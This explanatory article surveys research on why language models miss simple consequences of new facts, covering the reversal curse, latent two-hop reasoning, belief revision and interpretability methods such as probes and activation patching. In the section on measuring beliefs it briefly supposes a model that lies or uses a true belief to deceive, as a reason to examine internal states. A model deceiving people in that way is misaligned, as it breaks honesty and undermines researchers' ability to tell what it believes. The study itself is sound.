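# Why language models fail to build coherent chains of beliefs and symbolic inferences from new information

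## What is a belief in a language model, and how does new information reach it?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to answer questions, treating the question as the opening of a text and producing the answer as its continuation. Language models pick up a great deal of information about the world in learning to predict text, and people who use them as a source of information expect their answers to be consistent. Someone who tells a chatbot that a company has moved expects its later answers about the company's location to change and its answers about the company's founder to stay the same. Language models often fail to meet this expectation. A model may repeat a new fact correctly but miss its simplest consequence, or keep a conclusion after the reason for it no longer holds.

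Aaronson recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) how the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to write a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which is 17 million lines long, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Models that can do this still lose track of much simpler consequences under certain conditions, and a general inability to reason can't explain why.

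### From text to the next token

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "in" gains information about "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then processes each position separately. Each layer takes the vector at a position and adds its result to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each token that could come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability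 and "banana" a low one.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. The program picks a fairly probable token, appends it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

Information in this design moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. A result that first appears in a high layer can reach a lower layer only if the model writes it out as a token, which the next pass processes from the lowest layer up. This is why models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the written steps as an external memory. Inference without written steps, called latent reasoning, has to fit within the available layers.

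The model's weights are the numbers that govern all these computations, and they come from training. In pre-training, developers show the model the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts or towards a narrower goal. In one common form, people rate the model's answers, and the training favours the kind they rate highly. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. The context changes from one conversation to the next. It is the text the model is processing, including what it has written so far.

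### Two invented facts and three routes

Suppose a model has to take in two new facts, "Ilse Marrow founded Tern Labs" and "Tern Labs is based in Bodø". Bodø is a real town in northern Norway, but Marrow and Tern Labs are invented, so they can't have appeared in any model's training data.

The facts can reach the model through training. A developer fine-tunes the model on texts that contain the two sentences, which changes its weights, and the model can then use the facts in any later conversation, even when the context doesn't mention them. Researchers can also edit the weights directly to alter a single fact.

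The facts can arrive through the context, when a user types the two sentences before a question. This doesn't change the weights, so attention heads have to fetch the facts from the text each time the model uses them, and a new conversation starts without them.

A model can also add information to its context by writing it. If its chain of thought contains "Tern Labs is in Bodø, so its staff live in the far north", later forward passes process that sentence much as they process the user's words, whether or not it is true.

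Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much a model's own reasoning text affects its probability estimates. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about uncertain questions, such as how likely a player in the party game Werewolf was to be the werewolf. For each case they sampled several pieces of reasoning, which differ because the choice of tokens is partly random, and from each piece they sampled several probability estimates. The weights and the question were the same for every estimate in a case, and about half of the variation in those estimates came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

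Whichever route the two facts take, certain answers should follow, and some of them should change if Tern Labs later moves to Tromsø, another Norwegian town:

| Question | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded Tern Labs? | Ilse Marrow | Ilse Marrow |
| In which town is the firm that Ilse Marrow founded? | Bodø | Tromsø |
| In which county is Tern Labs? | Nordland | Troms |
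| In which country is Tern Labs? | Norway | Norway |

The founder question requires using the first fact in reverse, from the firm to the person. Models that learned the fact in training can fail at this, a problem called the "reversal curse". The town question is a two-hop question because it requires both facts. They are linked by Tern Labs, the "bridge entity", which the question doesn't name. The move requires belief revision. The model has to change its answers about the town and county but keep those about the founder and country, without being told which answers to change.

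### Three ways to measure a belief

Here, a belief is a proposition that a model treats as true. Researchers look for beliefs in the model's answers, the probabilities it assigns and its internal states.

A model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but one answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, games of Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, the degree of belief, had to account for all 16 answers. For the most capable models, a number inferred from one group of answers put the other answers in the right order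 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The results were much worse for weak models.

Probabilities come in two kinds, and it is easy to confuse them. A model can state one in words ("I am 75% sure"), or a researcher can read off the probabilities that it assigns to the next tokens. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn token probabilities into a degree of belief, or credence. They pose the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every way of assenting, as(p), and of every way of dissenting, ds(p), and define

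cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The division excludes evasive replies. If a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.20 to "no" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.20 to remarks about being only an AI, its credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

These measures can disagree. A model might have a credence of 0.75 by this formula, state a probability of 90%, and then turn down a bet worth taking at any probability above 60%. There may still be a belief behind these outputs. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often used different thresholds when the same decision was framed as a bet and as a choice between two kinds of error, but their decisions in both framings still tracked one underlying number. They interpret this as a belief that the model translates badly into figures. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive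 power of all the other answers combined.

Hofweber and colleagues point out that their formula captures only what a model reveals when asked, so it fails for a model that can lie. This is one reason to examine a model's internals.

### Looking at internal states

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. They feed the model sentences they know to be true or false, record the residual stream at some layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart from these recordings alone. A successful probe shows that some property of the internal state separates the groups, but that property may not be truth. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes by Azaria and Mitchell, which had scored above 80% on common facts. The original sentences contained no negations. When the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to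 between 40 and 60%, close to guessing, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had found a property that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

The logit lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last, and it needs no extra training. With the two-hop question about Ilse Marrow's firm, a researcher could check whether "Tern" becomes probable in the middle layers before "Bodø" becomes the most probable answer at the final layer. Pan and colleagues report that Li and co-workers used this method and found intermediate results of latent reasoning in the middle layers. If the bridge entity doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret, because the conversion suits the format of the final layer and a middle layer may store the entity in some other form. Even if it does appear,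 the lens doesn't show whether later layers use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal state to produce its answer. A researcher runs the model on one context in which Tern Labs is in Bodø and another in which it is in Bergen, then copies an internal state from the Bergen run into the Bodø run and lets the model finish. If the answer switches to Bergen, the copied state helped to determine it. If the answer doesn't switch, the information may have reached it by another path. A positive result applies only to the prompts tested and doesn't establish what the state means.

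That last difficulty is worse for beliefs than for grammar. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the word "People": changing its internal representation from plural to singular should make the model continue with "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect on output, because a model can use a true belief equally well to inform or to deceive. They therefore call an internal representation belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria together. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its output. Early evidence for uniformity was discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found that truth could lie in different directions of the internal space for affirmative and negative statements about the same cities.

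### Whether models have beliefs, and why those should cohere

Some philosophers think the search for beliefs in language models is misguided. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train these models from start to finish to predict tokens, any beliefs the models have concern statistical correlations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and tracking the truth helped them reproduce. It could also help a model predict text.

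Hofweber and colleagues grant that a language model may represent the world, but argue that a model with pre-training alone has no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a representation in such a model is defective only if it predicts text badly. A false but simpler picture of the world would therefore not be defective if it predicted the text better. On their view, fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers changes the standard, and the internal states can then become beliefs. They concede that human raters reward what they take to be true, which is not always what is true.

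They argue similarly about coherence. Training a model only to imitate text doesn't encourage consistency, because the text is full of contradictions. Training it to be truthful does, because the world contains no contradictions. Real models have had both kinds of training, so inconsistent answers in a test may be either a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of inconsistent sources. Testing with invented facts avoids much of this problem, because the internet has no conflicting reports about an invented person such as Ilse Marrow.

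Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that one could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. But explaining the failures requires only the weaker, predictive sense of the word, and their evidence supports using it for capable models. Weak models need more care, because if a model has no stable degree of belief to begin with, saying that it "failed to revise its belief" may misdescribe what happened.

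Coherence takes several forms. Logical coherence concerns full belief. A model should not accept both that Tern Labs is in Bodø and that it isn't, and it should respect what follows from its beliefs. Probabilistic coherence concerns credences, which should obey the laws of probability, so that cr(p) and cr(not p) sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues rest this norm on a result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 that the firm is in Bodø and 0.6 that it isn't. Lowering both by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, reduces the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the firm is in Bodø, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is elsewhere. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a smaller error whatever the truth is.

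The standard rule for coherence over time, conditionalization, is that after learning evidence E, the new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in that claim given E. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that this rule applies to present models. They argue that fine-tuning and editing act on a model from outside, and that it is unclear what would count as evidence for the model. They keep only the requirement that its beliefs fit together afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein are also wary of applying the rule to changes in the weights, but they think some such requirement may be reasonable within a single conversation. Their view seems better for information in the context, because a user who types "Tern Labs has moved to Tromsø" has supplied something that works as evidence and can fairly expect the answers that depend on it to change.

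When new information doesn't change a model's answers, the kind of failure matters. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), separates fundamental failures, which stem from how models are built and appear across many tasks, from robustness issues, where a model seems competent until the wording changes slightly. A third category covers weaknesses confined to one domain. A model that never names Tern Labs' founder, however the question is worded, may have a fundamental failure. One that can answer "Who founded Tern Labs?" but has trouble with "Tern Labs was whose creation?" has a robustness problem. The categories overlap, and which failures belong to each can change as models improve. The survey classes sensitivity to framing as a fundamental failure that also shows up as a lack of robustness, but Smolin and Wilder found it strong in small models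 and largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose decision thresholds they compared.

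## Why does a fact learned in training not yield its simplest consequences?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on "Ilse Marrow founded Tern Labs" until it can always say what Marrow founded. When asked who founded Tern Labs, the same model may be no more likely to name Marrow than to name a random person. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and demonstrated it with invented celebrities.

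They had GPT-4 make up names and matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In one group of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another group of 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be turned round. The largest model they fine-tuned, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, then answered new questions with this accuracy:

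| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the marking required an exact match, which is harder for a description than for a name. The zeros don't appear to hide partial learning, in which the right name becomes more probable without becoming the most probable. Statistical tests found no difference between the probability of the right name and that of a random one. Meta's Llama-7B and smaller versions of GPT-3 failed in the same way, and a dataset more than ten times as large didn't help.

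Models could easily deduce "B is A" when "A is B" was in the context, so the failure was specific to facts that they had learned in training.

Berglund and colleagues also tested facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4's training data contained and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

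### What has changed in newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it from the preceding Wikipedia text, and as known only if the model also answered differently worded questions in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33%. The models also found reverse questions harder than direct ones. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they didn't know directly, and reverse questions were among those that improved most. Google Research's summary of the study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, reports that even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 11 to 12% of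 facts.

That is far above the zeros of 2023, but the tests aren't equivalent, because many Wikipedia facts probably occur in both orders somewhere in the training data. When researchers control the order, newer models can still fail almost completely. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used ordinary next-token prediction to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 4B on many invented facts in both orders and some in only one. The model scored near 0% when asked to reverse the one-way facts. More text doesn't remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that a few facts are very common in text and most are rare, so even the whole internet will contain many facts in only one order.

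Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and concluded that newer models have the reversed fact but can't recall it. But a model that stores the fact in only one direction could produce the same result. If "Ilse Marrow" is among the options, the model can start from her name, recall what she founded, and see that it matches the question. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model propose candidates and check each one forwards.

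### A table of associations

Training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B from a context that contains A. Answering the reverse question requires predicting A from a context that contains B, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training on the sentence never directly reinforces that prediction. This alone doesn't explain why nothing carries over from one direction to the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out why for very simple models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*.

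In the simplest case, the model is a table. Each row stands for the current token, each column for a possible next token, and the entry s(x, y) is a score for y coming after x. The model converts a row of scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Σ exp(s(x, v)), summed over all tokens v.

Training on "x, then y" raises s(x, y) by the step size times 1 − p(y | x) and lowers every other score s(x, v) in that row by the step size times p(v | x). Scores in other rows do not change, because p(y | x) does not depend on them.

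This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens: Marrow, Tern, Bodø and Bergen. All scores start at 0, so every token has a probability of 25%, and the step size is 4. One training step on "Marrow, Tern" adds 4 × 0.75 = 3 to Tern's score in the Marrow row and subtracts 4 × 0.25 = 1 from each of the other scores in that row. One step on "Tern, Bodø" likewise adds 3 to Bodø's score in the Tern row and subtracts 1 from each of the others.

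| Current token | Marrow next | Tern next | Bodø next | Bergen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrow | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Tern | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Bodø | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bergen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Tern" after "Marrow" is now about 95%, and so is the probability of "Bodø" after "Tern". But the "Bodø" row hasn't changed, so the model's predictions after "Bodø" are still guesses. The probability of "Marrow" after "Tern" has even fallen, from 25% to under 2%, because training on the firm's location lowered the probability of every other word in the "Tern" row.

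The table also shows why two facts don't produce a third. To get from Marrow straight to Bodø, the model would need a high score in the Marrow row under Bodø. That score is −1, the same as Bergen's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues call this property intransitivity, and they prove a version of both results for a one-layer transformer. If the model first writes "Tern", however, the next prediction uses the Tern row, and the two steps together reach Bodø with a probability of about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%. (Deeper networks have some capacity to join two stored facts without writing, which is a separate question.)

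One experiment tested whether adding layers fixes the reversal curse, in which a model that learns a fact in one order fails to infer it in the other. A 24-layer model was trained on 140 pairs of invented entities in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. It learned every sentence it saw almost perfectly, but did no better than random guessing on the unseen order of those 60 pairs.

The table has no place for relations such as "founded" and "was founded by", so it couldn't learn that one is the inverse of the other. Real models can learn this. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on invented families. After reading that A is the father of B, the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" with accuracy above 95% under the best training conditions. The training text never stated that fact, so the models had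 to have learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. But this question gives A and asks for B, which is the order in which the training sentence named them. When the question gave B and asked for A, accuracy dropped sharply. The order of the names caused the drop, and training on both orders reduced it. A diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write from left to right, showed no such drop.

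The table also has a separate entry for every pair of tokens, whereas in a real network many associations share the same weights. Training on one pair can therefore change the scores of pairs that are not in the training data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, use this effect by adding training statements that seem uninformative, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

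Their argument rests on a known result that gradient descent in a model of this kind tends to settle on the weight matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when patterns repeat. A single pair has four possible links: A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B. The fact requires a link of strength 1 from A to B, and the two identity statements require links of strength 1 from A to A and from B to B. If the remaining link, from B to A, is 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. If it is 1, the norm is 2. The smallest-norm solution therefore includes the reverse link, even though the training data did not require it.

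Ma and colleagues tested the method on a real model, Llama-3.2-1B. After they fine-tuned it on 100 made-up married couples, its accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50%. This required the wording "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and plainer identity statements never taught the model to reverse anything. So left-to-right models can avoid the reversal curse, but avoiding it took carefully designed data. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token and 10% when names were three tokens long, a difference the table can't explain.

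### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to how models represent the things that names refer to. When a model reads "Ilse Marrow founded", its lower layers combine the tokens of her name into a representation of her. When it completes "Tern Labs was founded by", its upper layers have to produce a representation of her that the model can turn into her name. Ordinary training doesn't make these two representations match. If they differ, which Wang and Sun call inconsistency, what the model learned about Marrow as a subject isn't linked to the representation it needs to give her name as an answer.

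To test the idea, they replaced names with a single learnable vector for each entity and each relation. They trained standard transformers on facts about one set of entities in both directions, and on facts about another set in one direction only. They scored the models on the missing directions by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, whether they had one layer or 18.

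This seems to contradict the 24-layer experiment by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, which also used one token per entity. But their model was trained on 140 two-way pairs, while Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities to teach the rule and trained for three million steps. A model may need far more examples to learn reversal as a rule, although neither experiment isolates the effect of their number.

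Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth.

They blame a second problem as well, which they call entanglement. A model can't adjust its representation of a person directly. It can only adjust the weights that turn names into representations, and similar names use some of the same weights. Suppose the representations a and b of two people come from patterns of hidden activity α and β. A training step of size η that involves both people changes a by

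Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the training loss. The first term is the correction meant for a, and the second is a share of the correction meant for b. With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so b's correction enters a at half the weight of a's own.

To address the inconsistency, they use a design based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts internal representations instead of words. One part of the network turns names into vectors, and another predicts the vector of the missing entity. Training moves this prediction towards the vector that the first part computes for the right entity and away from those for other entities. Marrow therefore has the same vector whether it is the subject or the answer. The model learned to reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers and as more entities shared a name. With 20 entities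 per name, the deeper versions' performance fell close to zero.

They added a memory layer to reduce entanglement. This layer is very wide, and only a few of its units respond to each name, so different names share hardly any units. Performance improved greatly, but a standard transformer with the same layer still failed, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic obstacle.

These experiments show that the two problems are enough to cause the curse in purpose-built models, but not how much each contributes in a commercial chatbot. The design also depends on knowing in advance where each concept appears in the text, and on a one-to-one match between names and the things they name.

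The two accounts answer somewhat different questions and fit together fairly well. The table explains why learning one fact doesn't directly strengthen its reverse. Wang and Sun explain why a model trained on many reversible facts still doesn't learn a rule for reversing new ones.

Most other remedies teach the second direction separately. Golovneva and colleagues train on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Another method hides parts of a sentence and trains the model to restore them. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that this helps only if training sometimes hides the entity that the reverse question will ask for. When they never hid it, accuracy on reversals was 0%. In models that had learned to reverse facts, they found that the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear probe found no consistent mapping between them. The models seemed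 to have stored two separate facts, although a linear probe could not detect a more complicated link.

### The same facts in training and in the context

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or placed the documents in its context, then asked the same questions. On the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, the model's accuracy was almost perfect with the documents in context and close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always gave higher scores to names it had been trained to predict, whatever description it was given. One would expect this if training mostly raises the scores of whatever came second in the training text.

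The gap was narrower for other kinds of inference. One test used syllogisms with nonsense words, such as "all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp." Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because simple word association gives the right answer for some syllogisms, but learning from context worked much better. In a test of composition, the model had to apply a made-up procedure, similar to taking a derivative, to combinations of rules it hadn't seen together. Learning from context again worked better, especially with few examples.

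Fine-tuning alone even produced some successful reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on the real world but described in nonsense words. To give an example in ordinary words, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer "eagles are a type of bird". The hardest questions were about categories for which the training documents gave only one fact, the larger category they belonged to. Putting the documents in the model's context hardly helped with these questions.

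Since models draw these inferences well in context, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draw them before training. It rephrased and reversed individual sentences and, given all the documents in context, wrote out conclusions that connected one document to the others. They added its output to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the celebrities as the model with the documents in context, and often better on the hierarchy. In terms of the table, this fills in entries that the original sentences left empty. It doesn't give the model a general ability to work out consequences from its weights, so a consequence that nobody generates may still be missing.

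Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tried a similar approach on 75 invented news items, with 375 questions about what followed from them. One item defined a new operation, "addiplication", as (x + y) · y, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family did well when the item was in context but poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone. The best remedy was to have the model write questions about a news item, answer them in a separate conversation with the item in context, and then train on the questions and answers without the item. For the larger models, this worked nearly as well on mathematics and coding as having the item in context.

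When Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer in the training text, the models learned almost nothing from the questions and answers. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. The model can already predict the answer from the news, so the answer produces hardly any training signal. The table's update rule has the same property, because the push towards the right token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 25% gets a push of 0.75, and one at 99% gets 0.01. Park and colleagues warn that textbooks and scientific papers could cause the same problem, since they often define a term and then apply it in the same document.

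In most fine-tuning runs, as the models got better at answering from their weights, they got worse at using the same news when it was in the context. Longer training often reversed this decline.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the fact in a usable form or that the question failed to retrieve it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, distinguished these explanations using invented countries and capitals. They trained one copy of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and a second copy on the same facts in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on new facts, all written as statements.

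Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts. On a list format that neither had seen in either stage, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements scored 0% and the other scored 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored 0% after training four times as long on the new facts. The first stage helped even when its answers were wrong or when it concerned currencies instead of capitals, so its benefit came largely from teaching a way of responding to a kind of request.

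Jang and colleagues traced the difference to what they call the context state, the model's internal state at the last position before the answer. They used activation patching on the copy that had seen only statements. With the list format as input, they replaced the context state with the one the statement format produces, and accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement cut accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. A context state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, as did one from a question about currencies. The transplanted state therefore made the model retrieve an answer its weights already held, rather than supplying the answer itself.

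The context state also matters while the model is learning. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the training sentences the same but shifted the context state during training towards the one that another format produces. They then removed the shift and tested the model with "The capital of X:", a format they hadn't used to compute the shift. Accuracy was 94.3%, against 2.4% after ordinary training and 10% after a random shift.

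These experiments show that a model can learn a fact almost perfectly and still fail, even with zero accuracy, on a question about it in the trained direction. They don't show that the weights contain the reversed fact and need only the right context state to produce it, because all these formats run from country to capital. It is less clear how often such failures happen in large models, since Jang and colleagues tested models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 60% of the list questions correctly before any intervention, which suggests that its pre-training had already taught it part of the skill.

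## Why can a model know two facts and fail to join them?

Suppose a model has learned both invented facts in training and can reliably say what Ilse Marrow founded and where Tern Labs is. It may still fail on the two-hop question "In which town is the firm that Ilse Marrow founded?" if it has to answer immediately, without first writing "Tern Labs". To answer immediately, it has to get from Marrow to Tern Labs and from Tern Labs to Bodø in one forward pass, which researchers call latent two-hop reasoning.

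The one-layer table of associations couldn't chain two facts this way. But large models have dozens of layers, and their design allows lower layers to find the firm and higher layers to then find its town. It is hard to tell whether training produces this arrangement, because a model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking either step.

### Right answers without reasoning

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The answer is Yoko Ono, and the bridge entity is John Lennon. But Ono's name and the song's title occur together in many texts, so a model can learn to link them directly, without involving Lennon. A model can also do fairly well by guessing if, for example, most of the people in a test come from a few countries and it always names a common one.

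Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, blocked both routes as far as possible by leaving out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training data, and questions that models could guess. On their measure of how well models combine facts, the best models scored 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. An overall score for latent reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of facts were tested.

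This filtering can't be perfect, because nobody can check every document in a huge training set. Invented facts are a cleaner test.

### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 trios, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. For 450 trios, the training data also contained the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with written steps, as examples of combining the two facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two separate facts. Every question and answer came in 30 wordings.

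When tested on those 243 trios, the models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions if they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy on these questions was 0%. The two open models, whose probabilities the researchers could read, also showed no sign of partial learning. They gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken at random from another question.

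Balesni and colleagues tried two repairs on Llama 3 8B. A forward pass goes through the layers in order, so it can chain two facts only if it reaches the first before the second. Wrong ordering can't be the whole problem, because if training scattered facts across the layers at random, about half the pairs would end up in the right order. They first forced the order anyway, by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. They then added a training signal that rewarded the model for forming the bridge entity (the spouse who links the two facts) at layer 10 whenever it read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the trios it practised on, but not for the others.

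Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts appeared together. It scored above zero without writing out steps if both facts about a trio were always in the same training document. It also did so without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts about the relevant trio among facts about ten others. The same-document result may not involve two steps, since a text that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model a direct link between them.

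The strongest evidence that latent two-hop reasoning is possible comes from experiments that combine invented and real facts. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned about Scala in pre-training, but Hassan-Virtanen doesn't exist, so no text could have linked her to Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, nearly a third of what its recall of the real facts would have allowed.

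Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch similar to the one Wang and Sun blame for the reversal curse. The internal state that makes the model output "Hay" as Russ's spouse may differ from the state it forms when reading "Hay", and the model learned to look up Hay's birthplace only from the state it forms when reading. But this doesn't explain why models do better when one of the facts is real, a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues and that they did not explain.

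### Where the second step breaks down

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) located the mismatch in a model small enough to study closely, an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on a made-up world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity and relation has its own symbol, and each entity has 20 facts, for 40,000 in total. A two-hop question consists of an entity and two relations. The question about Marrow's firm would be "Marrow, founded, based in", and the model would have to output "Bodø".

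The training data contained all 40,000 facts on their own, along with 273,600 two-hop questions and their answers. These questions drew only on 95% of the facts, which one might call the practised facts. The other 5% were isolated. The model learned them, but it never saw them inside a two-hop question. New two-hop questions can combine the two kinds of fact in four ways:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
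|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Reaches 100% after long training |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves later still |
| Practised | Isolated | Stays near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Stays near chance |

The model could recall an isolated fact when asked directly and use it for the first step, but never for the second.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues traced the computation with the logit lens. In terms of the running example, "Tern Labs" was already highly probable by layer 5 at the position of "founded", while "Bodø" started to become probable only above layer 5, at the position of "based in". The model was finding the bridge entity in its lower layers and the answer in its upper layers.

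Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the lower layers represent the bridge entity the same way whichever fact leads to it. Suppose the model has also learned that Tern Labs won a certain prize. Reading "prize, won by" should then produce an internal state for Tern Labs as well. The researchers used activation patching to copy such a state, at layer 5, into a two-hop question that had reached the same entity by another route. If the states are interchangeable, the model should still give the right answer. Early in training it usually didn't. States from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to combine two practised facts. States from isolated facts began to work later, at about the time the model began to correctly answer questions whose first fact was isolated. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using it.

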